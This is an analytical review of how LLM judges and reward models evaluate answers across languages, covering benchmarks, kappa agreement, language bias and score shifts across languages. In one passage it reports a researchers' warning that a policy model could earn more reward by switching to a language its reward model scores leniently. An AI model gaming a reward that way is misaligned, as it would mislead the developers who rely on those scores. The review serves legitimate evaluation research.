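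The twelve evaluators averaged 66.7% overall (the paper's text gives 68.9%, which its results table doesn't support), and only GPT-4 and Skywork exceeded 70%. Much of the low average comes from the safety subset, on which eight of the twelve scored below 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.8% on it, which means it nearly always preferred the harmful answer to the refusal. Son and colleagues attribute the low safety scores to the adversarial prompts they used to build the subset. Without safety, GPT-4 would average 82.6% and Skywork 74.8%, so which evaluator ranks first depends on how much weight a developer gives to refusals.

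Son and colleagues grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Languages with over 1% count as high-resource, those with over 0.1% as medium, and the rest as low. Averaged over all evaluators, accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English, by 12.8% in linguistics and 18.4% in safety.

On reasoning tasks, accuracy was higher in low-resource languages, probably because a language model wrote the wrong solutions. Its mistakes are easier to spot in a low-resource language than in a high-resource one, where it can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Any benchmark with machine-written answers can have this problem, because the language affects both the difficulty of the pairs and the skill of the evaluator.

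A sixth subset avoids the problem by keeping the content identical in 122 language varieties. Each variety has 50 items based on Belebele, a set of reading tests that human translators prepared. The good answer is an intact test, with a passage, a question and answer choices that belong together. The bad answer mixes these parts from different tests, with the same mix in every language. The evaluator scores each answer, and Son and colleagues calculate a Language Consistency Index:

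LCI = (1/N) × Σ (ΔS_i / ΔS_max)

Here N is the number of languages, ΔS_i is the average score of the good answers minus that of the bad ones in language i, and ΔS_max is the largest such difference in any language. If the only two languages are English, with a difference of 4 points, and Amharic, with a difference of 2, the index is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The proprietary judges scored close to or above 0.8, while the open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6.

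Good answers tend to score lower and bad answers higher in languages with less data. The open judge Prometheus2-8x7B gave one intact test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it commented that the question had nothing to do with the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised how well the passage supported the question. Intact and scrambled tests are meant to be easy to tell apart, so these failures suggest that the judge could not follow the text at all.

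Son and colleagues also tested whether scores on their benchmark, MM-Eval, predict how well a reward model picks correct answers. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each problem in a multilingual set of competition mathematics, then had five reward models each pick the best one. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in how often the picks were correct (p = 0.03). RewardBench scores explained 23% and M-RewardBench scores less than 1%, and neither result was statistically significant. The test covered only five reward models and one subject, so it is weak evidence that MM-Eval is the better guide in general. It does show that a reward model with a higher score on translated pairs doesn't necessarily pick better answers.

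### Human preferences in seven languages

MM-Eval uses human preferences only for its 444 chat pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for every pair. They started with 125 English instructions and translated 20 of them by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. Five language models answered each instruction in the instruction's language, giving ten pairs of answers per instruction. Annotators rejected 245 pairs, leaving 2,205, of which 1,242 are in English.

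A native or near-native speaker compared the answers in each pair on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, the annotator chose the better answer or declared a tie, and wrote a reason for the decision. A second person reviewed the work, but only one person labelled each pair, so agreement between speakers was not measured.

Ties make accuracy hard to interpret here. Annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have 94.6% accuracy on safety. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore rely mainly on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines precision P (how often the judge is right when it uses the label) with recall R (the share of the label's true cases it finds) as 2PR/(P + R). A judge that always answers "tie" gets zero for the other two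 labels, so its macro-F1 on safety is only about 32 out of 100.

The researchers tested twelve judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a macro-F1 of 49.4 and an accuracy of 68.8%. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B followed with macro-F1 of 46.8 and 46.5. The results by language contradict the usual expectation that English comes first:

| Language | Macro-F1, mean of twelve judges | Usable verdicts, mean of twelve judges | Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accuracy of always giving the most common label |
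|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 52.0 | 92.3% | 83.1% | 60.7% |
| Urdu | 44.3 | 93.9% | 67.7% | 55.7% |
| Spanish | 37.4 | 96.8% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| French | 35.6 | 99.2% | 63.7% | 75.9% |
| Norwegian | 35.1 | 92.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| English | 32.2 | 86.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| Yoruba | 31.4 | 73.3% | 73.2% | 69.4% |

The scores don't show that these judges understand Hindi better than English. Judges declare ties far less often than people do, and the Hindi annotators also rarely declared them, with 2.0% on overall quality and 2.5% on naturalness. The French annotators called 95.1% of the naturalness comparisons a tie, and no judge came close to matching them. With so few annotators, that figure may reflect one person's reading of the guidelines. The English answers also came from older models. The extra English instructions don't explain the difference, because English scores hardly changed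 when the researchers kept only the 19 instructions that all seven languages share.

The loss in Yoruba is harder to explain away. Llama 3.1 8B produced a usable verdict in only 12.9% of the Yoruba comparisons, and Phi-4-mini in 1.9%. Even Qwen3-32B, which led in Urdu, fell to 73.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 always gave a usable verdict in Yoruba and were more accurate there than in English. The choice of judge matters far more for Yoruba than for French or Spanish.

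A majority vote among the five best judges did not recover the lost accuracy, reaching a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The five judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with the annotators (0.28), and in 8.9% of comparisons all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human label.

Asking the judge for reasons did not reliably help either. When it assessed all five criteria in one call, asking for reasons raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average, mainly because three small models produced more usable verdicts. With a separate call for each criterion, asking for reasons lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 points. People also read a sample of the judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu. When the verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations still gave a clear argument for it. A developer who doesn't read Urdu therefore cannot take a coherent explanation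 as a sign that the verdict is right.

On translated pairs, the best recent judge does almost as well in the remaining languages of M-RewardBench as in the six Western European ones, while the reward model still does worse in them. M-RewardBench does not cover languages such as Yoruba, Amharic or Malayalam, so neither result can be assumed to hold there. Translated pairs also cannot show whether an evaluator notices a stray foreign word or an unnatural phrase, or whether speakers of the language would have chosen the same answer. PRIMEAPE tests the last of these directly, but its most recent judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and later models may do better.

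## Does changing the language change the verdict?

An evaluator can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts on the same items, so researchers measure cross-lingual consistency separately. Most translate the whole item, so the question and all the answers are in one language. Others translate only one of two answers, which tests whether the evaluator prefers a language regardless of which answer is better.

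### How to read a kappa between languages

Studies that translate the whole item often report kappa, and its value depends on how the researchers code the verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of preference pairs in English and on 80% of the same pairs in Hindi, and an error in one language makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. The better answer appears first in half of the pairs. With only two possible verdicts, the judge gives the same one in both languages when it is right twice or wrong twice:

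0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the researchers record which answer won, A and B each make up half of the verdicts. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. If they record whether the judge was right or wrong, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0, even though the verdicts are the same.

| Errors in the two languages | Same verdict | Kappa, coded A/B | Kappa, coded right/wrong |
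|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same pairs | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 68% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Never on the same pair | 60% | 0.20 | −0.25 |

A judge that is usually right will usually agree with itself, which raises kappa under A/B coding even if its errors are independent. Right/wrong coding removes this effect, so kappa measures only whether the errors fall on the same pairs. For this judge, a kappa of 0.3 would mean less agreement than independent errors would produce under A/B coding, but more under right/wrong coding.

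### Verdicts on single answers

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on five tasks, using parallel data in 25 languages altogether. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use. Each judge saw one answer at a time and either marked it correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. The instructions were in English and named the language of the content.

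Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain. The right verdict was therefore always "correct", which makes the yes/no results equivalent to right/wrong coding. Averaged over the five judges, the published results are as follows:

| Task | Answers accepted as correct | Fleiss' kappa, yes/no | Fleiss' kappa, grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 91.8% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
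| Mathematics | 71.2% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 83.7% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 80.6% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Summarisation | 67.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| All tasks | 79.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Fu and Liu give an average kappa of about 0.3 in their abstract, higher than either average in the table. They conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable for evaluating multilingual output. However, most verdicts can stay the same across languages even when kappa is this low. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in question answering, so chance agreement was already about 95%. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that any two languages received the same verdict on about 96% of the items. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summarisation, but it accepted only 65.6% of the summaries, and the same calculation gives an agreement of 79%.

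High agreement is not enough either, because a judge that accepted every answer in every language would pass this test perfectly. The data contain no wrong answers, so nobody can tell how closely GPT-3.5 resembled such a judge.

Fleiss' kappa was lower for grades than for yes/no verdicts in 20 of the 25 combinations of judge and task. Fu and Liu suggest that it is harder to choose consistently among five grades than between two verdicts. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

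Fu and Liu also used Cohen's kappa to compare verdicts in each language with those in English. Agreement was generally highest for European languages. In question answering, kappa was between 0.30 and 0.61 for German and Spanish. In mathematics, Llama 3.3 had a kappa of only 0.002 for Telugu. Because verdicts were coded as right or wrong, this means that its errors in Telugu were unrelated to its errors in English, not that it was guessing. Agreement also varied by task, with values around 0.2 in mathematics and some reaching 0.8 in summarisation.

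Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Qwen 2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no steady trend, and on translation the 14-billion version had a higher kappa than the 72-billion one. The largest Aya Expanse model was more consistent than the smaller versions, though only slightly on translation. Despite its multilingual training, Aya had no clear advantage over the other judges. Its yes/no kappa averaged 0.27, the same as Qwen's and lower than GPT-4o's 0.34. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of multilingual training.

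Changing the prompt had a modest effect. Requiring GPT-4o to explain its grades in question answering raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 with a general rubric, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with a detailed one. Fu and Liu also propose a majority vote among several open models.

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) had judges decide whether answers to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages were correct. They paired each question once with the correct option and once with a wrong one, using the same options in every language. One of the judges, Jev, outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text.

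| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa over 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

These kappas are much higher than those from 2025, but the two sets are not on the same scale. Half of the answers are now wrong, so chance agreement is about 50%, as in the A/B coding above. If the verdicts were coded as right or wrong, kappa would be roughly 0.65 for GPT-6.1 and 0.5 for Jev. Both values are still higher than any average in the 2025 study, though the questions also differ. GPT-6.1 changes about one verdict in 45 when the language changes from English, so the general warning from 2025 no longer applies to the strongest judges on questions of this kind.

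Averages hide large differences between languages in Jev's results. Its verdicts matched its English ones on 96.8% of items in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba, although the benchmark classes both languages as low-resource. Across the low-resource languages, 10.5% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. This happened in 8.3% of its verdicts in low-resource languages and 1.9% in high-resource ones. GPT-6.1 did so in 1.0% of its verdicts in low-resource languages.

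Qwen tended to make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers it had accepted in English. Liu and colleagues give an example question that all three judges graded correctly in English. In Welsh, Jev accepted the wrong option, Qwen rejected the correct one, and GPT-6.1 made neither mistake. A test with only correct answers, such as the one from 2025, would have revealed Qwen's error but not Jev's.

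People can share a judgement but answer a yes/no question differently depending on their language. Asked "Is this answer not correct?", an English speaker who thinks it is wrong would normally say "no", while a Japanese speaker might say "yes", confirming that it is not correct. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) separates such answer habits from a model's underlying judgements. Both studies of single answers avoided this problem by keeping their main instructions in English, but developers who translate a yes/no prompt could run into it. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* also compares models' profiles of judgements about stories. In that setting at least, switching models changed the profile more than switching languages did.

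### Verdicts on pairs

Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, averaged over the 23 languages, to measure how well each evaluator's verdicts on the translated pairs of M-RewardBench agreed with its verdicts on the English originals. No evaluator reached 1, which would mean perfect agreement. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B on the translated pairs (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama had the higher kappa.

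The paper calls the measure "label agreement" but does not specify whether the labels are A/B or right/wrong, so a given value could be better or worse than independent errors would produce. Most of the disagreements were in ordinary chat. There were fewer on safety and reasoning pairs, where the benchmark has a more objective standard for the better answer.

Gureja and colleagues also looked at individual pairs in Indonesian, using the verdicts of six generative reward models, and found many pairs with weak or negative kappa. With only six verdicts per pair, a small change can have a large effect on kappa. Suppose five of the six models are right in English and five are right in Indonesian, but a different model errs each time. Four of the six keep their verdict, so agreement is 0.67. Chance agreement is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.72, so kappa is −0.2 even though only two models changed their verdict.

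*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) reports counts of changed verdicts, which are easier to interpret. It uses LLMBar, an English benchmark of 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated every item into Chinese and also rewrote it in a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve all the errors in the answers. Four judges then compared the answers in both orders. The table shows the results for items entirely in Chinese, and its accuracy columns count ties as errors. The kappas are calculated from the published accuracies and the share of verdicts that switched between right and wrong.

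| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts changed | Kappa, coded right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 0.50 |

DeepSeek changed fewer verdicts than GPT-4.1 mini but has a lower kappa. Because DeepSeek makes few errors, most of its agreement counts as chance agreement when verdicts are coded as right or wrong. Ranking judges by this kappa would put the least accurate judge first. The same effect may have contributed to the result for Gemma and Llama, if Gureja and colleagues coded their labels this way.

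The drop in accuracy understates how many verdicts changed. GPT-4.1 mini lost a net 6.2 points because about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong, while about 4% went from wrong to right. Using such a judge to compare two closely matched chatbots could therefore produce a different winner in Chinese, even if the judge's overall accuracy seems acceptable.

These changes may not all be due to the language. On average, translation into Chinese changed 12.7% of verdicts, and swapping the order of the two answers in English changed 12.1%. The judges were already unstable on these items, which come from LLMBar and include many designed to mislead evaluators. Yin did not test English paraphrases, which would have shown how many verdicts change when only the wording changes.

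Faulty translations could also have caused some of the changes. An automatic check for missing text, severe shortening and altered numbers flagged 19 of the 419 items. With those items removed, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed across the Chinese and mixed versions. The check can't detect a translation that corrects a mistake in the weaker answer, and no bilingual reviewers checked whether the translations kept the original meaning.

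Mixing languages within an item changed about as many verdicts as full translation, between 10.7% and 12.9%. It also made the judges more sensitive to answer order. Swapping the answers changed 18.1% of verdicts in the mixed version, compared with 14.9% in Chinese and 12.1% in English. For Gemini, the figure rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in the mixed version. Chinese users who keep English technical terms in their questions may therefore get less stable verdicts than a test in either language would suggest.

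### Two answers in different languages

A judge may also have to compare an English answer with one in another language, for example when a developer has a model answer the same question in several languages and keeps the best answer. *Gained in Translation* (2026) tells its judge that the responses may be in various languages and gives it a correct solution in English, so that the judge can choose the response closest to that solution in meaning. Many judges have to compare the two answers without such a reference.

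*Fairness or Fluency?* tests judges without a reference answer. The researchers used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. They kept 11,478 questions per language and paired each question's correct option with a wrong one. The seven judges were GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and two models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus. The researchers prompted them to disregard the language of the answers.

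When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Accuracy was higher in Italian than in Japanese and Chinese, although the researchers class Italian as having fewer resources, so the amount of training text can't fully explain the differences. The gap with English was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

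The researchers also translated only the question or only the answers, and concluded that the language of the answers usually matters more. However, the formulas printed for this test contradict their description of it. The "question effect" is given as accuracy in English minus accuracy with translated answers, and the "answer effect" as accuracy in English minus accuracy with a translated question. If the calculations followed these formulas, the conclusion would be reversed.

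The mixed-language test uses separate formulas that do match the text. Each comparison pairs an English answer with one in the target language, and the English answer is correct in half of the comparisons. The preference for English is the judge's accuracy when the English answer is correct minus its accuracy when the other answer is correct. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English, but 70% of the time when it is in Hindi, has a 20-point preference for English. It picks the English answer in 90% of the first set and 30% of the second, or 60% overall, compared with 50% for a judge without a preference.

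When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers to target-language answers in most of the languages. When the question was in the target language, Aya Expanse still preferred English in almost every language, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the target language, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language. Multilingual training doesn't guarantee neutrality, and a judge can also be biased against English. For French and Portuguese, all the judges were more accurate in these mixed-language comparisons when the question was in the target language.

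Yin found no such preference for English in a related test. The judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation and could declare a tie, which was the intended verdict.

| Judge | Tie | Chinese answer preferred | English answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
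| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |

The two results are compatible. The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to choose one of the answers, so a slight preference could decide a comparison when the judge did not know the correct answer. Yin's judges could declare a tie, and the answers they compared had the same content. Yin also used different judges and tested only Chinese, a language with plenty of training data. The tie test therefore provides no evidence about how its judges would treat an answer in Yoruba or Swahili.

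### Does fluency explain the preference?

Language models tend to favour text that they can easily predict. If a judge can predict an English answer more easily than the same answer in Yoruba, its apparent preference for English could be a preference for familiar text. Perplexity is the usual measure of predictability. It is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

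To test this explanation, *Fairness or Fluency?* first removed questions that a model could not reasonably answer without seeing the options. Each judge then answered the remaining questions in its own words, and GPT-4.1 inserted the correct and wrong options into that wording. This was meant to stop an unfamiliar style from raising the perplexity. Finally, the paper compared the perplexity of the inserted text with how strongly the judge preferred one option to the other.

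With answers in English and Chinese, M-Prometheus tended to prefer the more predictable answer, but the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge also favoured an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

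The researchers then fitted two regression models to the preferences:

Preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

Preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + an amount for the language pair

Adding the language pair as a predictor alongside perplexity improved the fit, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. The researchers conclude that a preference for low perplexity does not fully explain language bias.

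The conclusion is sound for perplexity as the researchers measured it, but the measurement is imperfect. They acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand, and that leftover differences in style could make perplexity seem less important and language more important than they are. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between languages. A model may split a Yoruba word into many short pieces, and the later ones can be easy to predict from the first few. Average perplexity can then be low even if the model handles the language badly, and the regression would attribute the difference to the language pair.

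Perplexity is also not the same as fluency for a human reader. An awkward translation may use common words that a model predicts easily, while a natural idiom may be hard to predict. The study did not collect ratings from native speakers, which would show whether the judges were penalising clumsy translations or the language itself.

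## Can scores be compared between languages?

The same answer can pass a fixed score threshold in one language and fail it in another, because its score can shift with the language. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured such shifts by having eight evaluators score the same answers in 23 languages. Answers in languages with less text on the web generally received higher scores.

### How far the scores shift

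Four of the evaluators were LLM judges that graded answers from 1 to 5: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. The other four were classifier reward models, two of them built on Llama 3.1 8B. The answers came from RewardBench and its translations in M-RewardBench, with about 100 items per language in each of four categories. To compare score levels, Zhou and colleagues used only the rejected answers, because scores for the chosen answers cluster near the top of the scale and leave little room for differences. They standardised each reward model's scores before averaging because each model has its own scale.

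| Language | Mean grade, four LLM judges | Mean standardised score, four reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores differ by about half a point between Hindi, the highest of the 23 languages, and Italian, the lowest. The reward models' scores have a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with each language's share of Common Crawl, so languages with smaller shares tend to score higher. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The association is weaker for the LLM judges.

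"Lower-resource" is relative here, because Gureja and colleagues class none of the languages in M-RewardBench as low-resource, and they class Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource. We therefore can't infer from the correlation what happens in low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Amharic. The correlation also has exceptions, such as Indonesian, which scores almost as low as English with the reward models despite having far less text.

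The shift in scores between languages is small compared with the differences between answers. The published test statistics imply that language accounts for about 1% of the variation in the judges' grades and between 1% and 7% of the variation in the reward models' scores. But the shift moves a whole language's scores in one direction, so it can still push many answers across a threshold.

The evaluators agree more on which languages get the highest and lowest scores than on how much each language shifts the score. Average scores per language had a correlation of 0.59 between the two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, but correlations were near zero for some pairs from different model families. A correction estimated for one evaluator may therefore not work for another.

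For the LLM judges, part of the shift may come from the instructions, which Zhou and colleagues had translated into each language. The prompt doesn't define the grades from 1 to 5, so a judge could apply the scale differently in different languages. The reward models received no instructions and their scores shifted too, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two newer judges, which they describe as "frontier" models:

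| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest mean grade | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Safety | 0.63 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 0.71 | 29.7 points |

GPT-4.1 mini is the smaller version of a 2025 model, and Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized open model from the same year. The results show that the shift extends beyond the original eight evaluators, but not whether it occurs in the strongest judges of 2026.

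### One threshold for every language

The last column of that table shows the practical effect. For each evaluator and category, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold at the median score and accepted answers in any language that scored above it. The gap is the highest acceptance rate for any language minus the lowest.

One of their examples is the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The chosen answer challenges the premise, and the rejected answer accepts it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, so it has perfect pairwise accuracy on this item. But the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter that blocks scores below 0 would block it in English but not in Ukrainian.

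Adding 8 points to every Ukrainian score in a benchmark would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged, because both answers in each pair would gain the same amount. On the safety pairs, this reward model had an accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

Zhou and colleagues do not state the threshold for the free-speech example. Elsewhere they give the same model's median safety scores as −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. Both versions of the answer would probably have passed a threshold near the overall median. The example shows that scores shift between languages, but it may not show how their own filter treated the answer.

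The headline figure from Zhou and colleagues is a 43-point gap between languages for the reward models. It comes from the harder chat pairs and appears to be an average over the four models, so individual gaps can be larger, such as the 44 points between English and Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues contrast the 43 points with pairwise accuracies above 90%, but they publish no accuracies for the harder chat pairs. Among languages with an accuracy above 95%, the largest gap was 34 points. Their accuracy table contains 22 reward-model results above 95%, 19 of them from one model, BTRM Qwen 2 7B, in ordinary chat.

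The accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhou and colleagues count a tie as correct, whereas Gureja and colleagues require the chosen answer to score higher. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, a judge that graded every answer 3 would be 100% accurate. The tie rule matters most for the LLM judges, which use only five grades. Even with ties counted as correct, only one of the eight evaluators, BTRM, averaged more than 90% over chat and safety.

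Accuracy also varied across languages. URM Llama scored 97% on English chat pairs but 56% on Hebrew ones, although the caption to the accuracy table gives the variation within each evaluator as 5% or less. Anyone who checked pairwise accuracy in Hebrew would have noticed a problem.

The results also fit poorly with earlier ones for the same models. In the figures from Zhou and colleagues, URM's chat accuracy falls by about 12 points from English to the average of the other languages, while Gureja and colleagues reported a loss of 20.8 points. For BTRM, the losses are 1.5 and 10.3 points, respectively. Ties can't explain much of the difference, because reward models output continuous scores and rarely give two answers the same score. The smaller sample may explain some of it.

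These problems weaken the claim that the evaluators looked equally reliable in every language, but they don't affect the basic argument that pairwise accuracy can't detect a shift.

### Higher scores or a narrower scale?

Testing with rejected answers doesn't show what kind of shift this is. Suppose an evaluator gives a good answer 4.5 and a bad one 2.0 in English, but gives their Hindi translations 4.0 and 2.5. Its scores are closer together in Hindi, perhaps because it has more trouble telling the answers apart. But a test that used only bad answers would suggest that it is half a point more generous in Hindi, and one that used only good answers would suggest that it is half a point harsher.

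Son and colleagues found this pattern in lower-resource languages using their intact and scrambled reading tests. The reward model scores from Zhou and colleagues are consistent with it. Once each language's average was subtracted, the standard deviation of the scores was largest in English, at 5.92, and smallest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7, among the 23 languages.

If the scale is narrower in Hindi, a filter may let through more bad Hindi answers and also block more good ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could earn more reward by switching to a language with higher scores. A model that already writes good answers would gain nothing by switching to Hindi if good answers score no higher there. Average scores for the chosen answers would help show whether the Hindi scale is narrower, but the paper reports averages only for the rejected ones.

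The safety results also need careful interpretation because in some safety pairs the question is harmless and the rejected answer is a needless refusal. A higher acceptance rate for rejected answers therefore doesn't always mean that more harmful answers are accepted.

Translation may also contribute to the shift in scores. Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated by humans, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate, followed by human checks, so the answers may differ in meaning between languages. A translation system could raise an answer's score by repairing clumsy grammar or blurring a harmful instruction. It can also make the text less natural, which would tend to lower the score. Son and colleagues warn that such artefacts can influence evaluators. Scoring human translations of the same answers would show how much of the shift remains.

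### Does uncertainty explain the shift?

Zhou and colleagues propose that evaluators judge answers more leniently in unfamiliar languages because they have a less definite idea of what good text looks like in them. This could raise scores in languages with less text, even though models usually perform worse in those languages.

To test this for the reward models, they measured how surprising each answer was to the language model on which the reward model was built. Their measure is the summed negative log-likelihood (NLL):

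NLL = −Σ log P(token | instruction and earlier tokens)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a sum over tokens, and less predictable tokens add more to it. When scores were averaged over all the reward models, languages with a higher NLL received higher scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

Zhou and colleagues chose not to divide the sum by the number of tokens, because models split unfamiliar languages into more pieces, which distorts the average. The undivided sum, however, depends heavily on the number of tokens. For URM's underlying model, the summed NLL averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the average per token was almost the same (33.97 and 33.52). These figures imply about 278 tokens per answer in Hebrew and 107 in English. Nearly all of the difference in NLL therefore comes from the number of tokens,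 and the correlation may show only that scores are higher in languages where answers take more tokens.

The averages are also suspiciously large. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a model that assigned them all equal probability would average 11.8 per token. A working language model should average much less, so values above 30 suggest an error in the calculation.

Three measures that do not use token probabilities provide better support. URM predicts five attributes of an answer, and languages in which the five predictions differed more had higher scores (a correlation of 0.73). URM also estimates the variance of its predictions, which had a correlation of 0.43 with the scores. For two of the LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgements with explanations for each answer and measured how much the five differed in meaning. This measure's correlation with the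 scores was 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1.

URM derives its score from the same five predictions whose spread is used to measure its uncertainty, so the spread could grow with the score for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Across individual answers, the spread and the score had a correlation of 0.92. The judges' figures depend on another model to decide whether two explanations mean the same thing, and that model may also work less well in some languages.

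Zhou and colleagues then tested whether an answer's language helps predict its score after accounting for uncertainty. For each reward model and category, they predicted the scores from NLL alone, then added language as a second predictor. Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 cases. It typically explained another 3% of the variation, but for Skywork-Reward-Llama on the harder chat pairs it explained another 19%.

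They also looked within each language. If uncertainty raised scores directly, the more surprising answers in Hindi should score higher than the less surprising ones in Hindi. The results contradict one another:

| Reward model | Category | Languages where higher NLL goes with higher scores | Languages where it goes with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Chat-Hard | 23 | 0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Chat-Hard | 0 | 23 |
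| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 23 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0 | 7 |

(The counts include only statistically significant relationships.)

Longer answers also have a higher NLL, so these results may partly reflect how each reward model treats length. Either way, they don't support a simple rule that uncertainty raises the score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is associated with the shift but does not fully explain it. Script, training data or translation could explain the rest, since all three vary with the language. A stronger test would be to change the evaluator's familiarity with one language, for example by training it further on ordinary Hindi text, and check whether its Hindi scores fall.

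### Subtracting an offset for each language

A developer can reduce a shift in a language's scores without knowing its cause. Zhou and colleagues calculated the difference between each language's average score and the overall average, then subtracted it from every score in that language. If Hindi answers averaged 3.7 and all answers averaged 3.3, each Hindi score would fall by 0.4. Raising the Hindi threshold by 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

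| Category | Acceptance gap before | Acceptance gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
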